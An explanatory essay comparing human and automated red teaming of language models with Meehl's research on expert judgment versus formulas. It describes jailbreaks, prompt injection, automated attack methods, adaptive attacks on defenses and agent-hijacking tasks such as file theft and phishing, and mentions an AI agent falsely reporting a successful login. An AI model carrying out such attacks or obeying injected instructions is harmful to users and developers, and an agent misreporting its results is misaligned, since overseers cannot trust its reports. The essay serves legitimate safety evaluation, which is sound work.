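# Human experts and automated attack generation in the search for harmful AI behavior

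## Red teaming, expert judgment and the question Paul Meehl asked

Red teaming means attacking or probing a system to find its failures before others do. Companies that build large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, red-team a new model before they release it and often continue afterwards. They look for leaks of private data, unequal treatment of different groups and ways a user could get the model to help with a crime, among other things. People can write the attacks themselves or use automated attack generation, in which a program, often itself a language model, writes, tests and improves attacks with little or no human help.

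A developer with a new model and a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on human experts and how much on automated attacks. The same money might pay for a month of work by a few specialists, or for the computing time a program needs to make many thousands of attempts. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field from the bank Capital One, cites the expense of human work as a reason for the turn to automation, because it limits how many test cases a team can produce and how varied they are. But cost per attempt is a poor guide on its own. Ten thousand variations on one idea may turn up less than a single attempt by somebody who knows where to look. An automated search can also find a weak spot that depends on a phrasing no person would think of trying.

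OpenAI has used people, programs and mixtures of the two. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe a mixed method in which people write a first set of attacks and a program then generates more. They also observed that the value of each method was shifting as models became better tools for red teaming, so their account describes late 2024 and may not fit later practice.

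### A scenario and its parts

Suppose an online garden shop runs a chatbot built on a language model. The shop has told the chatbot its staff discount word, "marigold", and instructed it never to reveal the word to customers. A red team wants to know whether a customer could get it anyway. The target is the model together with the shop's instruction and any filter on outgoing replies. The attacker's goal is to learn the word, and the rule for success is that the chatbot discloses it. A fixed target, a fixed goal and a rule for success make up one scenario, or test case. The attack is the message a tester then sends to the chatbot, posing as the shop's new manager and asking for the word.

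A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, must then decide whether the attack succeeded. Here a very short program could search each reply for "marigold", but it would miss a reply that gives the word away in a riddle and would count a reply that merely recommends marigold seeds as a successful attack. Purpura and colleagues note that keyword grading is generally easy to control but takes no account of meaning. Classifiers, which are models trained to recognize harmful text, do better but have trouble with kinds of harm missing from their training data, so many teams ask a second language model to act as judge.

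A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as a message that coaxes the garden chatbot into a hateful tirade. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the ones it should obey. The false manager's message is an example, because the chatbot should have followed the shop's instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the text in material the model reads, such as a customer review on the shop's site, and doesn't need to talk to the chatbot. Systems that look things up or operate other software are especially vulnerable to this. Purpura and colleagues instead define prompt injection as malicious instructions disguised as harmless input, and under that definition it overlaps more with jailbreaking.

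The attack success rate is the share of either attempts or scenarios in which an attack succeeds, and the two rates can differ widely. For example, if 30 of 1,000 attempts succeed, with 20 attempts at each of 50 scenarios, the rate per attempt is 3%. The rate per scenario is 4% if all 30 successes fall in two scenarios, and 60% if they fall in 30 different scenarios.

The figure per scenario also depends on the query budget, the number of times an attacker may try the target. If each attempt at a scenario independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 3%, this is 46% for 20 attempts and 95% for 100. Real attempts are rarely independent. The chance of success will be higher than the formula gives if the attacker learns from each refusal, and lower if the attacker keeps repeating an attempt that doesn't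 work. Even so, a success rate means little without the query budget, particularly when one side of a comparison is a program that can make many more attempts than a person.

### How programs attack

Gradient-based attacks need access to the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. The program uses them to calculate which small changes to an input would make an unwanted reply more probable, makes a change, and repeats the process. The result is usually a string of characters that means nothing to a reader, and a filter that flags improbable text will often stop it. If a model's parameters are secret, only its developer can run this kind of attack on it directly, although strings found on an open model have sometimes worked on closed ones.

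Search-based attacks need only the target's replies. Usually, one language model writes an attack, the target answers, a second model scores the exchange, and the first model uses the score to revise the attack and try again. PAIR and TAP are two well-known programs of this type. TAP grows a tree of variants and prunes the unpromising branches. Older programs more crudely swapped words for synonyms. Other programs translate a request into a language that the target's safety training hardly covered.

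Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model over many attempts, rewarding it whenever the grader records a success, so the model becomes steadily more likely to write text that works. Such training tends to settle on one successful trick and repeat it, which yields a high success rate but few distinct findings. The attacker also picks up the grader's errors, since it learns only from the grader's verdicts. Purpura and colleagues describe a further step in which the developer alternates between training the attacker and strengthening the target, so that the exercise produces a better-defended model as well as a list of weaknesses.

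### Who the human testers are

"Human red teaming" covers people with very different skills. Subject experts know a field such as medicine, law or the politics of a region. They may have no talent for tricking a chatbot, but they can tell whether its output is correct and whether it is dangerous. Ahmad and colleagues give the example of scientists who examined how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Security specialists instead know how to get past defenses, and some work for firms that sell red teaming as a service. Anyone can enter an open competition or bounty scheme, which pays for successful attacks, so the developer does not have to guess in advance who will be good at it.

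According to Purpura and colleagues, researchers have found that when paid crowds of non-specialists write attacks, many people can produce nearly the same prompt, which adds little coverage. A comparison between "humans" and a program may therefore involve almost any level of human skill, and its result will depend heavily on that level.

The value of red teaming also depends on which version of the model testers can access. Early in development, they may get a version without safety measures. The developer then learns the worst the model can do, but some of the findings may no longer apply to the finished system. Testers who get the released product face the same filters and monitors as a real attacker, but by then the public already has access to it.

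### Meehl's question

Psychologists were arguing about experts and fixed procedures long before language models existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book about how his profession made forecasts, such as whether a patient would respond to treatment or a prisoner would reoffend if released. Meehl asked whether the clinician or a formula forecasts better when both have the same information. His later co-author William Grove, in the retrospective *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), credited him with moving that question to the center of applied psychology.

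In clinical prediction, a person combines the information in his or her head to make a forecast. In statistical prediction, which psychologists also call mechanical or actuarial, a fixed rule turns the information into a forecast in the same way for every case. The rule can be as simple as counting. Clinical prediction can be careful and well reasoned. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) points out that an expert who can fully explain the reasoning behind a forecast has still made it in the head.

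In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) reviewed studies comparing expert judgment with formulas. The earliest they could find was from 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 people on parole from three Illinois prisons. He had 21 facts about each person, such as the type of crime, the sentence, age and previous offenses. Expert opinion had already settled which facts were good signs and which were bad, and Burgess counted them without weighting. Three prison psychiatrists, who had the same facts available, gave their own impressions of who would succeed. They left many cases undecided, while the count produced a forecast for everyone. The count was also more accurate overall, and in most later studies a formula did at least as well as the clinician.

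Practitioners often reply that the contest between expert judgment and formulas is artificial because they use both. Grove and Meehl accept this for research, where a psychologist may take ideas from patients one day and from statistics the next, but they deny that it helps when someone has to make a decision. A parole board, for example, must decide from the facts in a file whether to release a prisoner. If the formula supports release and the psychiatrist opposes it, the board can't follow both and needs to know which to follow.

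### Collecting information and combining it

Much confusion about Meehl's question comes from failing to separate collecting information from then combining it. A person or a procedure can do either step. The psychologist Jack Sawyer separated the two in 1966, in a review of the studies that had followed Meehl's book. Textbooks on hiring still teach this distinction as a grid. The version below follows *Strategies for selection decision making* (Gatewood and Feild, 2001), with hiring examples added.

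| How the information is collected | A person combines it | A rule combines it |
|---|---|---|
| By judgment | Pure judgment: an interviewer forms an impression and decides | Trait method: interviewers give ratings, and a formula adds them up |
| Mechanically | Profile interpretation: a manager studies test scores and decides | Pure statistical: a formula adds up test scores |
| Both ways | Judgmental composite: a manager weighs ratings and scores together | Mechanical composite: a formula adds up ratings and scores |

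Meehl's question concerns the choice between the two right-hand columns. It does not address who should collect the information, and a formula can include subjective impressions once someone has put numbers on them. Meijer and colleagues give an example with five imaginary candidates for a management job, each scored from 1 to 5 on an ability test, a conscientiousness scale, a life-history questionnaire and an interview. One candidate has 3.5, 2, 3.5 and 4, which sum to 13. Another has 4, 4, 3.5 and 2, which sum to 13.5. If the employer's experts decide that the ability test and the interview should count double, the totals become 20.5 and 19.5, and the first candidate now ranks above the second. Human judgment produced both the interview rating and the weights, but the combination is still mechanical because the same formula applies to every candidate.

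In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 article on simple formulas, Dawes argued that experts know which pieces of information, or cues, matter and in which direction each one points, but are much worse at combining cues that have no common scale. His most striking example is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Expert doctors examined biopsies, recorded a set of features for each and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival once a statistical model combined them.

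If Dawes is right, developers need to ask a more specific question than whether to use experts or programs. In the trait method, a toxicologist might rate how accurate a model's answer is and how hard the information would be to find elsewhere, and a fixed rule would then turn the ratings into a severity score. In profile interpretation, a program might run a million attacks and tabulate the results, and a committee would then read the table and decide whether to release the model. Both methods use people and programs, but Dawes's argument favors the trait method.

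Red teaming also includes work that Meehl never considered. People or programs have to generate the attacks, which is a search and produces no forecast to score. Some harms arise only from a combination of facts that look innocent one at a time, so a tester has to use configural reasoning, which means judging by the pattern of several cues when the meaning of one depends on the others. Testers must also notice what is new. Ahmad and colleagues report that when OpenAI had people probe the speech mode of its GPT-4o model, the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. Probably no one would have written a scenario for that in advance. Testing also requires judging how serious each find is and how much the search has missed, and this comes closest to the forecasting that Meehl studied. Finally, someone has to divide the labor, and a developer could sensibly let experts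 lead one part of the work and programs another.

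## What comparisons of clinical and statistical prediction found

When Meehl published his book in 1954, he could find only about 20 studies that compared clinicians with a formula on the same cases. According to Grove and Meehl, the formula was at least as accurate as the clinicians in every one. Meehl had originally counted one study in the clinicians' favor, but its statistics overstated the difference and it should have counted as a tie.

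In a 1943 study, Sarbin compared college counselors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's high school record. The counselors had both of these, plus notes from a preliminary interview, more test scores, measures of personality and vocational interests, and an eight-page form about things like the student's hobbies and the books at home. They then interviewed the student themselves. Even so, they predicted women's grades only about as accurately as the equation did, and men's less accurately. For men, the equation explained 8% more of the variance.

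Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia found a much wider gap. Psychiatric staff met before treatment to predict how each patient would do, and Wittman made a separate forecast using a scale that combined 30 ratings from the patient's history and examination. Some ratings were highly subjective, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, and the weights came from a reading of earlier studies. Grove and Meehl reproduce the results for five groups of patients, from unimproved to full remission. Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. Staff also judged the outcomes, probably with some memory of the forecasts, which should have helped the psychiatrists. The scale used the kind of clinical impressions psychiatrists already relied on, so most of its advantage must have come from how it combined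 them.

### The pooled results

A much broader count came in 2000 from Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than people. Grove and Meehl, who summarized the same project, explain how it worked. The team looked for every study published in English since the 1920s that compared the two methods on human behavior or health, and found 136, containing 617 separate comparisons. They took the median difference within each study. They then declared a winner only if the gap was about as large as that between 60% and 50% correct, or between correlations of 0.57 and 0.50 with the outcome. (A correlation of 0 means that forecasts and outcomes have no linear relation, and 1 that they line up perfectly.)

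By this standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, experts were more accurate in 8, and the two tied in 64. Because ties were as common as wins for the formula, the popular claim that formulas beat experts is somewhat too strong. But if the two methods were equally accurate, experts should have won about as often as formulas did. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find some field in which clinicians excelled, and they couldn't. The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to sampling error and to the extra information that clinicians often had.

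They also argue that a tie should count in the formula's favor, because the formula is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that deciding about a patient at a Veterans Administration case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. They admit that the formula isn't always cheaper. In the 1990s, a commercial computer report on a personality test cost about $30, while a psychologist earning $30 an hour could usually read the same profile in 10 to 40 minutes.

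A 2006 meta-analysis limited to mental health practitioners found a similar average advantage for statistical methods. It drew 92 effect sizes from 67 studies spanning 56 years. In the most rigorous subset of studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than practitioners. The size of the advantage depended on what the practitioner was predicting, the kind of formula and how much information was available.

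The main evidence on hiring and university admissions comes from *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues' 2013 meta-analysis of 25 samples from 17 studies. In every comparison, the experts had all the information the formula used. The table gives the average correlation between forecast and outcome.

| What they predicted | Formula | People |
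|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success, such as finishing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 individual samples, although the gap was tiny in a few. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74 and the formula 0.54. Some of the formulas had an unfair advantage, because a formula tends to predict slightly better for the group it was fitted to than for new people. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but judgment did not do better on either. For job performance, they estimate that an employer who hires 30% of applicants and combines the information by judgment loses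 about a quarter of the extra good hires that the selection procedure would otherwise add.

Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined earlier reviews of how well people judge the risk that someone will reoffend. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or before, 89% had serious flaws in method, and many treated a legal or administrative decision as a forecast, which it may not be. None of the reviews had compared risk assessment tools directly with unaided judgment. A later paper from the same group, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), brought together 31 direct comparisons covering 45,673 judgments. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did, even after the team allowed for the risk of bias in the studies.

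### Medicine is a closer contest

Doctors have done better against formulas than psychologists and parole boards have. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies in which doctors and statistical models forecast the course of a patient's illness. The review looked mainly at discrimination, which is how well a forecaster can tell patients who will have the outcome from those who won't. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher risk score than one who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. The median was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors. Of 124 direct comparisons, 31 favored the model, 35 favored the doctors and 58 showed no significant difference.

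The models were better at calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often one is right. A doctor may correctly judge that one patient is at greater risk than another but still greatly overestimate both risks. But only four studies compared calibration, and 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias.

The results for medical diagnosis look similar. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 46 comparisons between doctors and rules for diagnosing 13 conditions, including blood clots, fractures and appendicitis. Doctors and the rule missed a similar proportion of cases in 36 comparisons, though in nine of these the rule gave fewer false alarms. The rule missed more cases in eight comparisons and fewer in two, but in those two it also gave more false alarms.

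Many of the differences between doctors and statistical rules probably come from the thresholds they use. In a study of 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a clot in the lung, a cautious rule ruled out a clot for 24% of them, and 1.3% of that group turned out to have one. The doctors ruled it out for 67% and were wrong about 3.0% of those patients. The rule made fewer such errors by sending far more healthy people for tests, so these figures alone don't show which is more accurate. In a similar study of 7,940 patients, a rule with a less cautious threshold ruled out a clot for 69% and was wrong about 3.2% of them, compared with 68% and 3.1% for the doctors.

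One likely reason doctors did about as well as the rules is that they examined the patients themselves and could notice things the rule left out. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, doctors also recorded their findings on a structured form before giving an opinion, which may have led them to consider the same cues as the rule. And an emergency doctor who suspects a clot can often find out from a scan the same day whether the suspicion was right, whereas a parole board waits years to learn the outcome. Bias in the studies is not an obvious explanation, because the most common flaw that Sanders and colleagues found would tend to favor the rules. The formula's advantage in forecasting human behavior has lasted from Meehl's first 20 studies to 2025, but in medicine it is small or absent, at least when the measure is discrimination.

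### Why formulas do better

Experts are inconsistent, so a counselor who reads the same file on Monday and again on Friday may well make two different forecasts, while an equation gives the same answer both times. Experts also weight the same cue differently from one case to the next. Kuncel and colleagues give the example of an assessor who weights past accomplishments heavily for one candidate and lightly for another. There may be a good reason for the change, but if there isn't, it adds error unrelated to the outcome.

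The weight an expert gives each piece of evidence may be wrong even on average, because people pay too much attention to whatever stands out. For example, a charming interview can easily get more weight than it deserves because it is more vivid than a column of test scores.

Experts might reduce both faults with practice if they learned promptly how their forecasts turned out, but often they don't. A parole board may never hear what became of the people it released, and it can't learn how those it kept in prison would have behaved outside. Dawes, Faust and Meehl made this argument in the journal *Science* in 1989, and added that a forecast can help make itself come true. A student whom a college rejects as unpromising has no chance to prove the college wrong. People also tend to remember their successes better than their failures. All this is consistent with a finding from the meta-analysis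 that Grove and Meehl summarize, which is that neither years of experience nor length of training made much difference to how clinicians fared against the formula.

### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured a person as looking at the world through a lens made of cues. Later researchers turned the picture into an equation that separates a judge's inconsistency from poor weighting. Suppose a counselor predicts the grades of 200 students from three cues: a test score, the high school record and an interview rating. Once the real grades are in, a researcher fits two linear models, each a weighted sum of the three cues. One model predicts the actual grades as closely as possible. The other predicts the counselor's forecasts, and so describes how the counselor weights the cues on average. The counselor's accuracy is then

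*r* = *G* · *R*e · *R*s + *C* · √(1 − *R*e²) · √(1 − *R*s²)

where

- *r*, the achievement, is the correlation between the counselor's forecasts and the actual grades.
- *R*e, the predictability of the environment, is the correlation between the actual grades and the best linear model of them. It is the most that any weighted sum of these cues could achieve.
- *R*s, the judge's consistency or "cognitive control", is the correlation between the counselor's forecasts and the linear model of those forecasts. It equals 1 if the counselor always weights the cues in the same way.
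- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of the two models. It shows how well the counselor's average weighting matches the best one.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It is positive if the counselor departs from the usual weighting in the right direction, and it therefore serves as a measure of pattern reading.

The equation follows from splitting both the grades and the forecasts into a part that the cues explain and a remainder. If both are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the explained parts have standard deviations of *R*e and *R*s, and the remainders have √(1 − *R*e²) and √(1 − *R*s²). The remainder in a fitted linear model is uncorrelated with the cues, so the explained part of one side can't correlate with the remainder of the other. That leaves the equation's two terms, one for the explained parts and one for the remainders, each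 a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations.

A counselor with *G* = 0.95, *R*e = 0.6, *R*s = 0.8 and *C* = 0 is a good judge, whose average weighting is almost ideal and who applies it fairly steadily. The second term drops out, and *r* = 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.456. A linear model of the counselor applies the same average weights with perfect consistency, so *R*s becomes 1 and the correlation rises to 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. The best possible weights would raise it only to 0.60. In this example, inconsistency lowers the counselor's accuracy nearly four times as much as imperfect weighting does.

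In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tried this substitution with clinicians who had judged from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He built a linear model of each clinician's judgments and used it to judge the same patients. The models were generally more accurate than the clinicians, although they were built only to imitate them. Kuncel and colleagues report that later research has consistently found the same thing.

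A judge can beat the model only if the judge's departures from it contain enough insight. In the example, the second term of the equation is *C* × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48*C*, and it must make up the difference between 0.456 and 0.57. The counselor would need a *C* of about 0.24 to match the model and 0.30 to match the best linear formula. Kuncel and colleagues say that studies have usually found *C* to be zero or very small. Experts may have some real insights, but these are too few or too unreliable to make up for the noise.

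### Improper linear models

Goldberg's models still required a record of each expert's judgments. In his 1979 article, Dawes showed that much cruder formulas also work. He called a linear model "proper" if its weights are the best ones for predicting the outcome in the data at hand, and "improper" if they are chosen any other way. A model of a judge is improper, and so is a formula that gives every cue the same weight, like Burgess's count for parole. Even random weights predict surprisingly well, as long as each one has the right sign.

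It seems odd that the weights should matter so little, but a small calculation shows why. Imagine three cues, adjusted to have the same spread, whose best weights are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. If the cues have no correlation with one another, the correlation between the best weighted sum and a plain sum is

(3 + 2 + 1) / (√3 × √(3² + 2² + 1²)) = 0.93.

If the best formula has a correlation of 0.60 with the outcome, as in the counselor's case, the plain sum has a correlation of about 0.56. That is well above the counselor's 0.456, even though the plain sum gives the strongest and weakest cues the same weight. Useful cues often overlap, which makes the weights matter even less. For example, students with high test scores also tend to have good school records. If each pair of cues has a correlation of 0.5, the plain sum correlates at 0.98 with the best formula and 0.59 with the outcome.

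Mistakes about a cue's direction reduce accuracy much more. If the formula subtracts the weakest of the three uncorrelated cues instead of adding it, the formula's correlation with the outcome falls to 0.37, below the counselor's. Equal weighting therefore depends on knowing which cues to use and their direction, which is the knowledge Dawes credited to experts.

Equal weights also help when data are scarce, because they aren't fitted to the sample. Weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect its accidents, so they do worse on new cases. Grove and Meehl add that if the best weights differ a good deal between two clinics, a plain sum will usually do better in either clinic than the weights borrowed from the other. In their meta-analysis, however, properly weighted formulas did best and plain sums of raw scores did less well. This may be partly because, when raw scores are added, a cue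 that runs from 0 to 100 will outweigh one that runs from 1 to 5.

### Objections and replies

Clinicians have raised many objections to this research. Some said the tasks were artificial, because reading test profiles for a researcher is different from working with patients. This is true of some studies, including Goldberg's, but Wittman's psychiatrists made their forecasts at a regular diagnostic conference, and Sarbin's counselors met their students. The dispute also concerns real decisions, such as parole. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with the Pennsylvania parole board, which considers people with maximum sentences of two years or more for release once they have served half.

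Grove and Meehl found that in most of the 136 studies the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and that no study gave the formula extra information. This contradicts the suspicion of others that researchers had withheld information from the clinicians. Many studies were therefore more generous to the clinicians than the standard in Dawes, Faust and Meehl's 1989 article, which held that a fair comparison gives both sides the same data and tests the formula on cases that weren't used to build it. The clinicians' extra information makes their losses more convincing, but it also makes the 64 ties harder to interpret. Some clinicians may have tied only because they knew more, in which case the formula was better at combining information. Someone choosing between an expert and a formula in practice might reply that knowing more is part of the expert's value.

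A third complaint was that the researchers had picked poor clinicians. But the studies included people at every level, from novices to highly trained medical specialists, and experience made little difference. Grove and Meehl also give a hypothetical example in which 20 studies in a field each test five clinicians, and only one or two of the hundred beat the formula. A clinician who expects to do the same is claiming to be in the top 1% or so, and should have a track record to prove it. Even the one or two who beat the formula may just have been lucky, since nobody tested them again. This argument doesn't rule out that a few experts are better than the formula.

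A more practical worry is that a formula from one hospital may not suit the patients of another. Grove and Meehl accept that it will probably lose some accuracy. But if it was 20% more accurate than clinicians in several places, a loss of 10% still leaves it ahead, unless the local clinicians are unusually good or the local patients are very different. Staff who trained elsewhere also bring habits of judgment that nobody has tested on the local patients. A hospital can check the formula by having a clerk count its correct and incorrect predictions over a few hundred cases.

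Clinicians have also objected that statistics describe groups, whereas clinicians treat individuals. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette, who can choose between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and a revolver with five. Even though he will play only once, he would be foolish to think the odds don't matter. They admit that the objection raises a real difficulty, because any individual belongs to many groups with different odds. An insurer's estimate for a 75-year-old man will change when it takes account of his heart defect, and again when it takes account of his daily five-mile walk. Narrower groups fit the individual better but soon contain too few people, since just ten yes-or-no facts divide the population into 1,024 groups.

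Grove and Meehl also grant that an expert should overrule the formula on learning a rare and decisive fact, such as a broken leg, though they doubt that clinicians can usually recognize one. They have a strong general argument against overruling it. On yes-or-no predictions, the expert and the formula are equally accurate when they agree, so if experts were right in most of the cases where they disagree with the formula, they would be more accurate overall. The studies show that they aren't. But this argument covers all disagreements together, and most of them may only reflect experts' inconsistency. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had looked separately at the cases where experts had a definite reason to disagree.

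### Conditions behind the result

All these comparisons needed an outcome that somebody could check, such as a student's grades, whether a parolee returned to prison, or whether a scan showed a clot. Grove and Meehl left out studies whose results they could not express as a correlation, a hit rate or something similar. Some outcomes were themselves judgments. In the hiring studies, job performance often meant a supervisor's rating, and errors in the ratings would have made both the experts and the formulas look less accurate than they were.

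Researchers also chose a fixed set of cues in advance. Sarbin's equation had two and Wittman's scale had 30, and each formula used the same cues for every case. Somebody had to think of those cues and find out that they mattered, usually with the help of experts, but the experts got no credit for that work when researchers compared accuracy. A study of this kind can show that a counselor combines test scores badly, but not whether a counselor would have been the first to suspect that test scores were worth collecting.

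Finally, there were many similar cases, as in Burgess's parole study. Kuncel and colleagues point out that an employer with few applicants can still build a formula by taking the weights from published research or asking several experts to agree on them. But without a run of comparable cases, nobody can check whether the formula or the expert is doing better, so the reply about counting hits and misses no longer applies. The cases must also stay similar over time. Kuncel and colleagues respond to the objection that jobs change and leave a formula out of date. They say that early studies of managers' work found much the same dimensions as recent ones, and that a linear formula still works when the right weights shift, unless a cue suddenly reverses its direction. They say nobody has ever observed such a reversal in research on hiring.

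## Why searching for failures differs from predicting outcomes

Red teaming meets few of these conditions. A parole board must make a forecast about every case it is given. A red team chooses what to try and looks for an input that makes the target misbehave, and one such input may be enough. The more this difference changes the task, the less the evidence favoring formulas applies to red teaming.

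### The best find counts

A forecaster's score is an average over all cases, so every bad forecast lowers it, whereas a red team's result depends on its best finds. If a tester sends the garden shop's chatbot 99 useless messages and one that extracts the discount word, the shop has a problem to fix, and the other 99 messages matter only for the time and money spent on them.

Inconsistency is less of a fault in searching for failures than in predicting outcomes. A counselor who weighs the same cues differently from day to day loses accuracy, but a tester who varies their approach may find more failures than one who doesn't. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which language models tried to break into the same insecure computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%, but GPT-4o-mini took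 98 different paths in 100 runs. The paper recommends Flash-Lite for confirming weaknesses reliably and GPT-4o-mini for finding as many ways in as possible.

Disagreement among people can be useful for the same reason. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten security professionals attacked a university network of about 8,000 machines. The study tested ordinary computer security, not language models. Each professional found between 3 and 13 valid vulnerabilities, but together they found 49 different ones, most of which only one or two people noticed. Ten testers can all be right when they find different vulnerabilities, whereas if ten psychiatrists gave ten different forecasts for one prisoner, most of them would have to be wrong.

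Grove and Meehl argued that a clinician who claims to be among the few who can beat a formula should have a track record to prove it. A tester doesn't need one, because a successful attack proves that the failure exists, even if the tester found it by luck. Scoring a search by its best find therefore helps a large and varied group of people. It helps a program only if the program varies its attacks, which a model that keeps repeating one successful attack does not do.

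### Wrong guesses are cheap

A red team can often keep guessing until an attack works. A parole board can't do this, because a wrong decision can keep someone in prison for extra years or lead to another crime. A failed attack usually takes one query and a little computing time, so if success is also easy to check, an attacker can try almost anything and keep what works. Understanding why an attack should work then matters less, and the number of attempts matters more. Being able to keep trying helps programs more than any other difference between search and forecasting.

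Repeating requests can uncover many failures, even without any skill at writing attacks. An earlier team had tested 17 jailbreak methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta, with about 50 tries per request. The best method succeeded on 88% of requests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used no jailbreak. They put each plain request to the same model 50 times, on a setting that makes its replies vary widely, and got at least one success on 83% of requests. The two teams used different graders, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but most of the 17 methods had done much worse than 83%.

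Making many guesses becomes less practical when an expert has to check the results. In the study by Lin and colleagues, eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings. The team also tested its own AI agent, ARTEMIS, a program in which language models plan and carry out a series of steps. Of the reports from one version, 18% were invalid, compared with 45% from the other. For example, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in to a server that had in fact returned it to the login page. If a toxicologist needs an hour to judge each answer, checking ten thousand attempts is no longer practical, and a person who makes a few well-chosen attempts regains some of the advantage. Failed attempts may also expose real attackers. In its July 2026 safety report on the model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic points out that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection.

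### The target changes

Kuncel and colleagues said that nobody doing research on hiring had ever seen a cue reverse direction. In red teaming, this can happen whenever a developer responds to a finding. Once the developer has trained the model to refuse a trick, or added a filter that recognizes it, the trick's past success rate is out of date, and the trick may work worse than a plain request.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of indirect prompt injection on an agent that ran on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack in an existing public collection succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used while developing it. *The Attacker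 Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

A fixed list of attacks, applied the same way to every target, is the closest thing in red teaming to one of Meehl's formulas, and it does worse than methods that adapt. A person can study how a defense works and reason about what it fails to cover, and a search program can adjust its attacks based on the target's replies.

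Over a longer period, improvements in language models may favor automated attackers over people. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target language models, using four attack methods that imitate human persuasion. Attacks worked well when the attacker scored at least about as high as the target on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but success fell steeply once the target was ahead. The team predicts that people will become less effective as targets improve, because human ability stays the same while attacking models can improve too.

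That study included no human attackers. Its forecast represents a human red teamer by a single test score, which leaves out specialized knowledge and the ability to invent a new approach. Panfilov and colleagues mention that people discovered strategies that automated methods had not produced on their own, such as spreading a request over several messages, and that these strategies often worked on many models.

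### No list of harms is complete

In Meehl's studies, the outcome to be predicted, such as grades, relapse or survival, was defined in advance. A developer searching for harmful behavior can't list every way a model might do harm, but an automated attack program needs a goal and a rule for judging success before it can start. Someone has to think of the harm first, which gives people an advantage over programs.

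The public collection of scenarios that CAISI used, for instance, omitted several serious risks. CAISI's staff added tasks in which the attacker tries to run a program on the user's computer, steal the user's files in bulk, or send personalized phishing emails to everyone the user is due to meet. The agent often carried out these tasks, which more attempts at the original scenarios would not have revealed.

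Human choices also affect what a program finds among the harms it looks for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. Some instructions just told the attacker to make the model behave badly, while others named a single risk and divided it into categories. The team then ran 22,500 attacks with the same attacking model and method, varying only the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad kind of harm or one very specific harm than when they named something in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when the instructions explicitly defined the harm. A program's results may therefore partly reflect how someone wrote its instructions, and not only what the program can do.

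### A program's win would not simply repeat Meehl's result

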